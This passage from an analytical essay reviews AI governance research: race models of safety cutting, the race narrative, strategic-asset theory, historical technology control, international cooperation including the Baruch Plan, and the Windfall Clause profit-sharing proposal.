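| Rivals know the gap, and the best performer always wins | Yes |
| Each side knows only its own capability | The gap has no direct effect |
| Luck largely decides who wins | Little or not at all |
| A laggard can win by deploying early, and enmity is moderate | Yes |
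| A laggard can win by deploying early, and enmity is high | No, a gap can be more dangerous |

This weakens the case for secrecy as a way to keep a safe lead. A leader that stops publishing might discourage a distant rival, but it might also keep a capable and hostile one just far enough behind to gamble. Stafford and colleagues say outsiders could in principle reduce the danger either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. They warn against treating either as the best policy, since reducing the enmity between the rivals may work better.

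That advice is much better supported than any claim about the gap, because in all three models greater enmity increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. The gap may also affect whether rivals can agree to avoid a race, as Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution*.

The models count disasters caused by deploying the technology, but not a war that a state starts to stop its rival from winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) includes that danger in its argument against an American race to superintelligence. People who favor such a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But on the same assumptions, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack. A large lead could then be very dangerous, even if it gave the leader plenty of time for safety tests.

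The argument depends partly on how sure the rival is that superintelligence is close and that an attack would stop it. A government that doubts either may prefer to wait. The subject was still open in 2025, when Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* collected papers by specialists on how such a race could affect stability.

### Can talk of a race create one?

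Some researchers object to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. They worry about corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

The models show how talk could have such effects. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 when enmity is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If politicians and journalists persuaded both sides that losing would be a catastrophe, enmity might rise to 0.8. The safety level would then fall to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 50%, even though neither side's technology had changed. Talk can also persuade people that a small advantage will decide everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues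 warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could increase risk in this way.

A false belief about a rival can be enough to drive a race. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support building an American one if he had known the Germans would fail.

The usual reply is that the competition is real and won't go away if researchers describe it differently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh largely accept the premise. They write that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, including competition between companies for a small pool of talented researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Refusing to study races would also make it harder to learn how to avoid them. In the agenda, Dafoe cites their paper and treats the race narrative as a subject for research, asking how far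 policymakers and the public already think in terms of a race.

The reply works well for conditional claims, such as "if rivals are close and hostile, they may cut safety", but less well for the claim that a country is in a race and must win it, which treats as fact much of what the models only assume. Some people who make that claim also benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against AI safety regulation. Such a motive is a reason to ask for evidence of how close the rival is and what it is trying to do, though it doesn't make the claim false.

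There is little direct evidence on how much the rhetoric matters. Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment can't settle the question, because even its comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment also surveyed members of the public, while the models describe the people who decide how many safety precautions to take.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to make cooperation between companies more likely. This seems better than avoiding the word "race", because people could still say when the competition really is close.

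### Has competition reduced safety effort?

Events in 2025 provide some evidence that competition has made AI development more dangerous. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competition invigorating and said his company would bring some releases forward. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

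That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its safeguards against severe harms. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change publicly. This clause is the clearest sign that a company's precautions may depend on its rivals', as they do in the models, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI ever made such an adjustment.

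The testing times are harder to interpret. Shorter tests could make models less safe, or they could reflect better tools or smaller changes between models. DeepSeek's success may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI also faced competition from Google and Anthropic and had commercial reasons to release products quickly. Nobody can observe how much testing OpenAI would have done without rivals.

Companies have also held back products while competition was intense. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and couldn't take the weights back after releasing them. OpenAI released the model in August. The delay shows that competition doesn't always override caution, but it lasted only a few weeks, affected one product, and did OpenAI far less harm than falling behind with its most capable systems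 would have.

An announced pause in training or releasing an AI model can show that competitors sometimes slow down, but it can't confirm or refute the race models, because all of them allow for caution. A company might pause because it has a comfortable lead, because it doesn't think a few weeks will decide the race, or because it would suffer most of the damage from an accident. It might also pause one activity while speeding up another. To judge a pause, an outsider would need to know what work stopped, for how long, what the company found, and whether it resumed because the system was safer or because a rival was catching up.

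A better test of Dafoe's proposition would follow the same companies for several years. It would record how far ahead or behind each company believed it was before every major release, and how much testing it then did. If leaders cut their testing when rivals came close, that would support the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the sharpest cuts came from capable companies that had fallen behind, that would support Stafford and colleagues. The test would require companies to share private estimates of their rivals and comparable records of their safety work, and many have commercial reasons to keep both secret.

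## Who controls a strategic technology: evidence from history

In the agenda, Dafoe asks when a state will take control of AI research, why countries will compete over AI industries, and how rivals might avoid a race or end one. GovAI's researchers looked for answers in the history of earlier technologies, including oil, radar, satellites and the atomic bomb.

### Closed research and national champions

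Dafoe distinguishes closing AI research (no longer sharing the results) from securitizing it (treating it as a matter of national security). In 2018 researchers published most basic AI work because they wanted recognition and believed in scientific openness. Most of the work companies kept private applied known methods. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as vital to military or economic power. He asks what legal tools a state could use, how companies and researchers would respond, and how likely securitization is before transformative AI arrives.

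Companies began closing their research without waiting for governments to act. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. So research can become closed long before a state treats it as a security matter, and a state that steps in later will have more secrets left to protect than if the research had been published.

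Dafoe thinks a few companies could take most of the profits from AI services, for three reasons. A good service attracts customers, whose data improve it. It costs a lot to develop but little to supply to one more user. Skilled people also cluster in places like Silicon Valley. According to strategic-trade theory, a government can gain by helping its own firms win such a market. Dafoe calls this form of economic nationalism "AI nationalism" or "AI mercantilism", and his examples of countries trying to build up their own firms include China's exclusion of Google and Facebook.

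Dafoe also asks whether a country like Canada can keep the returns on its AI spending or will lose its talent to California. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that researchers often overlook middle powers, even though these countries help shape the global technological order.

### Which technologies deserve a government's attention

A government that fears being shut out may end up protecting anything its industries call strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a test for whether a good or technology needs attention from the highest level of the state:

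Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset adds to economic or military strength. The externality can be a benefit or a harm, and individual military branches can ignore it just as companies do. Nationalization is how far the benefit or harm falls on one country and not on its rivals; the term doesn't refer to state ownership here.

Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. An army needs machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the guns don't need a president's attention. Basic medical research is important and companies spend too little on it, but it isn't strategic because rival countries also benefit from the discoveries.

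Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality.

| Kind | Why companies or military services neglect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | High costs and years of learning keep newcomers out | Aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | The benefits spread too widely for any one of them to collect | Railroads |
| Dependency | They ignore the national cost of losing a supply that few can replace | Nitrates in the First World War |

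A military service can neglect an infrastructure externality, as the German navy did with radar. It began working on radar in the early 1930s and for a time had better radar than the British, but didn't share it with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but nobody sent fighters to intercept it. The British, by contrast, had connected their radar to a working air defense system.

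The right policies for different externalities can conflict. For example, Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, which was expected to give ships more speed and a longer range. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

Ding and Dafoe applied the test to America's response to Japanese technology in the 1980s and 1990s. They chose this case because officials and industry groups had published dozens of lists of "critical technologies", enough time had passed to judge those lists, and the case resembles the rivalry with China. They also considered the reaction to Sputnik, but chose the Japanese case because economic and security worries were more entangled in it.

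They found that the US government had defined strategic goods too broadly in one case and too narrowly in another. In 1986 it treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five years of limits on imports. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which could have made the United States less dependent on Japan. But officials overlooked rayon. In November 1988 an American company called Avtex announced that it was closing, and it turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets. Approving a substitute would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

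In these examples, the test's results differ from American officials' judgments, but that doesn't show that following the test would have made the country richer or safer. Ding and Dafoe use their own framework to decide which labels were mistakes, and they acknowledge that other factors affected the outcomes. Japan's economic troubles, for instance, ended the long-term danger from its machine tools. Japan was also an American ally, so the case is an imperfect guide to competition with China.

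Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure externality the most important one for AI. Because AI is a general purpose technology, its full benefits may take decades to arrive and depend on many further inventions. Governments would then do best to fund long-term research and help their armed forces adopt commercial software. However, the debate has concentrated on dependency, especially on denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. American companies had about half the world market for those machines. If they stopped selling to China, competitors in Europe and Japan could take the business and use the revenue to catch up. The United States reduced this problem in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions.

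### How control shifts as a technology matures

Ding and Dafoe consider what a government should control. In her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), GovAI's Jade Leung examines what governments, companies and researchers tend to do. She argues that a technology with many uses, great economic value and importance to national security goes through three phases.

In the first stage, governments pay for research whose value is still uncertain, and researchers have the scarcest skills. In the second, companies turn the research into products, private money replaces public money, and knowledge spreads abroad. In the third, a few large companies dominate the market and come into conflict with the state, typically after a highly visible failure or misuse has alarmed the public.

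| Technology | Emergence and promise | Commercialization and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not yet reached in 2019 |

As the technology matures, the state falls behind companies in money and expertise, but it still makes the laws, which become easier to write once there are specific products and companies to regulate. The state and the companies need each other, since the state wants the best technology and the companies want customers. They clash when a company wants to sell worldwide and the state wants to keep the technology from its adversaries. For example, from 1999 American law treated commercial communications satellites as munitions. A European manufacturer responded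 by offering satellites without the American parts that would have brought them under US export rules.

Leung chose her cases by rating seven technologies as high, moderate or low on economic value, security relevance and generality, and taking the three with the best overall ratings. She excluded nuclear technology because she rated its generality low, and microprocessors because she rated their security relevance low. She studied all three cases in the United States, which led the world in many critical technologies for much of the twentieth century.

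Leung did not rate the security relevance of microprocessors as high, which is hard to accept. Ding and Dafoe consider chips strategic in all three of their senses of the word, partly because military aircraft, radar and electronic warfare systems depend on them. With a high rating, microprocessors would have ranked above aerospace, and their history might have been Leung's best guide to AI.

The three cases are also a weak test of her model, because she used them to refine it. Her predictions about AI are a better test. She expected AI companies to face more legal restrictions, especially export controls, although many people thought these companies were too powerful to regulate. She expected the industry to divide into companies that refused military work on ethical grounds and those that welcomed it. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, a bold prediction in 2019,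 a year after protests by Google's employees had led the company to give up a contract for analyzing drone footage.

The prediction about export controls has done well, though the controls have not moved steadily in one direction:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules to restrict exports of advanced chips to much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew them in May.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. It changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.
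- In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

The American government has gained control over who can buy advanced chips, as Leung expected. She also writes that the state "consistently" tries to keep such technology from foreign adversaries, but in 2025 the government treated access partly as something to sell.

Her other predictions have mixed support. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. At that point, the leading laboratories were all willing to work with the military. That February, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which suggests its employees had less influence than in 2018.

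Cryptography suggests that state control of a strategic technology does not always grow. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, but had relaxed most controls on commercial products by 2000, when foreign companies were selling similar software. Like encryption software, AI models and methods are easy to copy, so governments may keep control of chips for much longer than they can control what people do with them.

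AI could also develop too quickly for the pattern to repeat. The shortest completed phase in Leung's three historical cases lasted about nine years. In Dafoe's laboratory scenario, superhuman capabilities arrive within two years, which would leave a legislature little time to react.

### Six conjectures about cooperation

A state that controls its AI industry can also make promises about it to other states. Dafoe describes arrangements ranging from informal norms to nonbinding agreements, treaties and permanent institutions. Norms can develop without a signed agreement but tend to be crude, whereas a treaty can specify what counts as a violation but is harder to negotiate. He thinks cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak agreements between a few countries, and ends with institutions.

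He then offers six conjectures about when countries will cooperate on transformative AI.

| Cooperation is more likely if ... | How Dafoe thought AI compared with other fields in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Possibly better, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
| They trust each other in other matters | Better, because China and the West were on fairly good terms for rivals in an arms race |
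| They agree on what compliance means | Worse |
| Compliance is easy and quick to check in public | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| Being cheated would do little harm | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| There is little else to gain from cheating | Worse |

Dafoe doesn't say how much weight each condition should have, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that one can make up for another. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a country if its rival complies and nothing if the country catches its rival cheating in time. If the rival cheats unnoticed, the country suffers a loss.

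| Situation | Chance that rival cheats | Chance of noticing in time | Loss if unnoticed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 50% | 100 | −8 |
| Better inspections | 30% | 90% | 100 | +4 |
| More trust | 5% | 50% | 100 | +7 |
| Less harm from cheating | 30% | 50% | 20 | +4 |

The country should refuse the first agreement but accept any of the others. So the disadvantages Dafoe lists for AI don't rule out cooperation, and work on inspection could be valuable even if relations between the rivals stay bad.

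His optimism about trust was already doubtful when he published it. The United States had imposed the first tariffs of its trade war with China in July 2018, seven weeks before version 1.0 of the agenda, which discusses that trade war elsewhere.

### Four international bodies and the Baruch Plan

Dafoe also describes four kinds of international body that could help to prevent a race, each with more power than the last:

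1. A safety agency would set standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would also check compliance and authorize countries to punish violations.
3. A stronger body would have the means to enforce the rules itself.
4. An "Atomic Development Authority" for AI would build the most dangerous systems itself and have a monopoly on them.

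The two organizations in the second model enforce their rules differently. The WTO can authorize a country to retaliate against another's trade violations. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto a response. A body modeled on the IAEA would therefore have trouble disciplining the United States or China, the countries most likely to be in the race.

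The fourth model comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, added penalties that no country could veto. In a speech quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he told the UN that before giving up its best weapons, a country "must have a guarantee of safety".

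The Baruch Plan, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary, failed. It would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the negotiations lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

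Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the debate over controlling nuclear weapons from 1944 to 1951. Dafoe had suggested the case in the agenda as a rare example of governments seriously discussing international control of a technology that could destroy them. The main lesson is that radical proposals can win broad support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). For example, a government might endorse a plan because it expects its rival to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that secrecy may do harm, that technical experts can be crucial if they understand politics, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy.

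Dafoe's conjectures fit the failure fairly well. Both sides saw a terrible danger, but they distrusted each other and disagreed about the order of the steps. The Soviet Union also had a strong reason to continue its secret bomb program, because the United States would still know how to build bombs if the agreement collapsed. But so many conditions were missing that the episode can't show which mattered most. Researchers would learn more by comparing it with a success, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Dafoe had also suggested studying.

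The analogy with AI has several weaknesses. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, whereas governments may have to act on a future technology before it does such visible harm. In 1946 one government had the bomb, while several private companies are developing advanced AI. An authority could also take possession of uranium mines and nuclear plants, but not of every copy of a program. Leung's reason for leaving out nuclear technology also weakens the analogy, because governments can restrict a technology with few uses at much less cost to their economies.

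Timing may reconcile her finding that researchers lose influence with the importance of experts in the nuclear case. The physicists had their best chance to shape policy in 1945 and 1946, when officials still needed them to explain what an atomic bomb was.

### One institution or many

Countries that cooperate still have to decide whether to create a central body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons from international organizations for trade, the environment and security in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They selected examples to illustrate each advantage and disadvantage of a central body, so their paper is a guide to the trade-offs but can't show how often central bodies succeed.

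The argument for a single international body is that it would have more political power and would save governments the cost of attending many overlapping meetings, which matters most to poor countries with few diplomats. It might also stop governments and companies from choosing whichever forum suits them, though being able to switch can help countries leave a forum that isn't working.

One argument they give against a central body is that large institutions are slow and hard to change. The first round of postwar tariff negotiations, in 1947, took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986 involved more than a hundred countries and took over seven years. A central body may also have to weaken its rules to attract members. Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, but each one sets its own target for emissions.

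Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but committing to a bad design could be worse. They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to work together.

Their caution is hard to reconcile with the nuclear case. According to BlueDot Impact, governments are most open to radical proposals when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. The 1946 opportunity lasted only a few years, so a government that waited to perfect the design could have missed it. A possible compromise is to start with Dafoe's first model, a body that only sets standards, because it would do less damage if it were badly designed.

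AI governance was still fragmented in 2025. In July China proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation, and in August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. The OECD already had a set of principles, the G7 had a code of conduct, and the Council of Europe had a treaty. None of these bodies can inspect a laboratory or punish a country that breaks its promises.

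### The conjectures in 2025 and 2026

Relations between the United States and China have worsened since Dafoe listed them as an advantage. In April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145%, and China began requiring export licenses for several rare earth metals used in magnets and electronics. Each country was using the other's dependence on it as leverage, as Ding and Dafoe would have expected. After China announced broader controls in October, the two governments agreed to a truce.

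The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to the same report. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

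This modestly supports Dafoe's first conjecture, because two governments that distrust each other seem to have found a shared interest. The sequence also fits his expectation that norms come before more formal arrangements. However, neither step tests his conjectures about compliance and cheating. A country gives up very little by reporting an incident, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up their own crisis hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missile defenses.

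The dialogue is also weaker than any of Dafoe's four international bodies, since it doesn't yet set standards. AI still falls well short of his remaining conditions. A rival could train a powerful system in an ordinary data center, and the leading American and Chinese systems are close enough in performance that a few months of successful cheating might decide who is ahead. The talks will become a test of his conjectures if the two governments discuss a limit on what they build, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, and have to agree on how to check it.

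## The Windfall Clause and the search for ideal institutions

Governments that negotiate limits on AI also need some idea of the future they want. In the third cluster, AI ideal governance, Dafoe gives two reasons to think about this before cooperation is possible. People can steer events better if they know where they want to go, and rivals are more likely to cooperate if they can agree on an attractive goal. This cluster is the least developed of the three and consists mostly of questions, but it contains one fairly concrete idea, that people could agree now to share wealth nobody has yet. Several of Dafoe's colleagues turned that idea into a draft promise for AI companies, the Windfall Clause.

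### Values, institutions and visions

In the first of the cluster's three chapters, on values, Dafoe asks what publics, governments, companies and AI researchers want from AI, and how to settle conflicts between them. Because people's values change and may be mistaken, he also wants principles that will "learn with us".

Dafoe picks out two broad principles that conflict from the policy aims he had drawn up with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. Security means keeping AI safe and preventing new technologies from causing catastrophes. Autonomy means freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. If a small group could use AI to design a deadly virus, an authority that could inspect every data center and shut down any project might stop the group, but it could also shut down its critics. Dafoe thinks security may require central control or extensive surveillance of AI projects, although several cooperating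 powers might achieve it without either. He asks which arrangement would infringe least on freedom.

In the second chapter, Dafoe asks how to build institutions that neither a dictator nor an oppressive majority can take over. He lists the protections countries already use, including fair elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and federalism. It's unclear how well these would work for a world authority, whose critics could not take refuge in a country outside its control.

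The third chapter, on positive visions, is only a paragraph long. Dafoe writes that it is "foolish to squabble over relative gains" if this makes safe development less likely. For example, suppose a country would get 60% of AI's benefits by winning a race and 40% by cooperating. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% with a race and 90% with cooperation, its expected share is 30% from racing and 36% from cooperating. But if the chance with a race is 70%, its expected share from racing rises to 42%. An appealing vision is therefore most persuasive to governments that already believe racing is very dangerous.

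### Sharing wealth before anyone has it

If a few companies take most of the profits from AI, inequality is likely to increase. Dafoe gives Google, Facebook and Amazon as early examples of such "superstar firms", and thinks their growth may help explain why workers' share of national income is falling. He also asks whether AI companies will protect their inventions with patents or secrecy, and whether countries will support groups of companies in markets that have room for only a few.

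Governments could tax the companies that profit most from AI, but those companies might move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose two countries each tax half of a company's $100 billion profit at 25%, so each collects $12.5 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20% and the company moves all its profits there, that country collects $20 billion and the other collects nothing. The other then has a reason to cut its own rate below 20%. Dafoe asks whether countries could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to stop this "race to the bottom", or whether AI companies are so tied to particular places that they would stay despite higher taxes.

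Governments have partly answered the question about negotiation. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the tax's main rules, and many of the leading AI companies are American.

Dafoe suggests that commitments to share future wealth may be possible today for three reasons: people care less about distant costs, an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and nobody knows who will be rich. The last two reasons work together, as an example shows. Suppose one of two countries will end up with 100 units of wealth and the other with 1, each is equally likely to be the richer one, and a country's welfare is the square root of its wealth. Without an agreement, each country's expected welfare is 5.5. If they agree that the richer country will give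 the other 20 units, it rises to 6.8, so both should sign. Once one country has become rich, sharing would reduce its welfare from 10 to 8.9, so it would refuse.

The agreement also depends on both countries thinking they have a real chance of losing. A country that gave itself a 90% chance of winning would expect 9.1 without the agreement and 8.5 with it, so it would refuse before the race was over.

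### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to companies. A company that signed the clause would bind itself to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Dafoe was one of the six co-authors. OpenAI, a possible signatory that had hired O'Keefe, helped fund the work.

*The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its example clause has brackets like those of an income tax. The paper applies this clause to a hypothetical company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

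| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits. It would keep at least half of every extra dollar, so it would never gain by earning less. The thresholds rise with world output because a profit that looks enormous today may look ordinary in a much larger economy. The 1% bracket would give the company and the charities practice while the sums are small, and the early payments would make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

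When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose profits reached the second bracket. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. Technology companies have since reached that bracket too. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $120 billion before tax, or 0.11% of world output, and would have owed less than $100 million under the clause.

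A payment of $488 billion, shared equally among ten billion people, would come to about $49 each. The money could do a lot of good if it went to the poorest people, but it would be a poor substitute for wages if AI had put most of humanity out of work. O'Keefe and colleagues want the payments to be large enough for the problems they address, but on these numbers their brackets achieve that only if unemployment stays limited or the company's profits are much larger.

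### Is it legal, and why would a company sign?

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts usually defer to directors' business judgment but expect donations to be "reasonable". The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative brackets, the payment exceeds 10% of profits once profits reach about 1.9% of world output.

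O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year from 2060 onward, forever, and they discount future payments by 10% a year:

Expected cost = 0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9<sup>41</sup> + 0.9<sup>42</sup> + ...) ≈ $649 million

The Windfall Clause report compares the Clause's cost, $649 million, with the $414 million in cash (in 2010 dollars) that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. This makes the Clause look more expensive than it is, because the $649 million covers the whole promise and Gilead's figure covers a single year.

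The Windfall Clause report compares the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but the options were reasonable when Facebook issued them because such success was so unlikely.

The legal argument is plausible, but it depends on windfall profits remaining unlikely. If the same company had a 20% chance of owing these sums starting ten years after signing, the expected cost would be about $340 billion. Directors would then find it much harder to justify the promise, when the public had the most reason to want it. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

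Companies also have less to gain from an early agreement than the two countries in the calculation above. A losing country receives part of the winner's wealth, but a losing company gets no special share of a rival's payment, which goes to humanity in general. Uncertainty keeps the expected cost of the promise low, but the company still needs another reason to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing the clause could bring a company public goodwill, easier recruitment and less political risk. On recruitment, they cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A promise about 2060 would probably not have nearly as large an effect, because employees can judge a company by what it does now.

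"The Windfall Clause" uses Union Minière as its historical example of political risk. The company mined in the Belgian Congo and earned huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars, to be spent on social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company was making.

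### Evasion, enforcement and taxes

A company facing a payment of $488 billion would have a strong reason to look for a way out, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider several. If it moved profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of the whole group. If it first paid the profits out as dividends, it would break the law, because it must set aside what it owes before it pays shareholders. If it sold its AI business to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, so it would still owe a payment. But there would be no sale price if it split off its AI business and gave the new shares to its own shareholders, so the contract would have to bind the new company as well.

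Enforcement is a more serious problem. A company earning almost 2% of world output would be one of the most powerful organizations on Earth, able to outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that these measures can't guarantee payment.

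Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage in a race. The proposed remedy is to let signatories pay in shares instead of cash, so that they could raise new money by selling shares with a prior claim on the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues say that if bad incentives are unavoidable, the Clause may not be worth pursuing.

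"The Windfall Clause" leaves open who would distribute the money. It calls for distributors who spend the money effectively, answer for their decisions and have public legitimacy, but who are also acceptable to the companies. These aims can conflict. For instance, elected distributors might be more legitimate, but voters in rich countries might not choose to spend the money where it does the most good. The paper also leaves open whether to give equal shares to each country, equal shares to each person, or more to poorer countries.

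The main democratic objection is that elected governments should tax the windfall and decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxation and agree that it has more legitimacy. They defend the Clause because a single company can adopt it without waiting for legislation, and because it could reach people in countries that host no AI company. A national tax would mostly benefit the country that collects it.

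They also say that the Clause isn't meant to replace taxation, but this is hard to reconcile with one reason they give companies for signing, which is that governments may then be less likely to tax them "excessively". At the American federal rate of 21%, the company in their example would owe about $1.05 trillion in tax. If its promise persuaded the government to halve that bill, the public would lose more in tax than the company paid out under the Clause.

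In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested releasing a company from its promise if its taxes and donations together exceeded a reasonable limit. The full report proposes that an independent body decide whether a new tax is good enough to replace the Clause. That protects a well-designed global tax, but it doesn't help if legislators never pass one because the Clause has made them less worried.

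A company could also make every payment the Clause requires and still decide alone what its AI systems do. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of control for later work.

### Promises that survive surprises

Even a company that wants to keep its promise may find that the wording no longer makes sense. O'Keefe gives three reasons for this in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a guide to contract law for readers who aren't lawyers. People may know the possible outcomes but not which will happen, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what situation they will face but have no experience of anything like it.

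In his example from an American court, a business had rented a neon sign before wartime rules restricted lighting at night. The sign became useless, and the court released the business from the contract. O'Keefe concludes that agreements about life after advanced AI should leave some binding decisions until people know more, but limit those decisions in advance. He examines five legal tools for doing this. The last column applies each tool to the Windfall Clause, mostly with invented examples.

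| Tool | How it works | Possible use in a Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One side keeps an offer open for the other to accept later | A charity can choose shares instead of cash |
| Impossibility doctrine | The law releases the parties after a drastic change | A company stops paying if war destroys its business |
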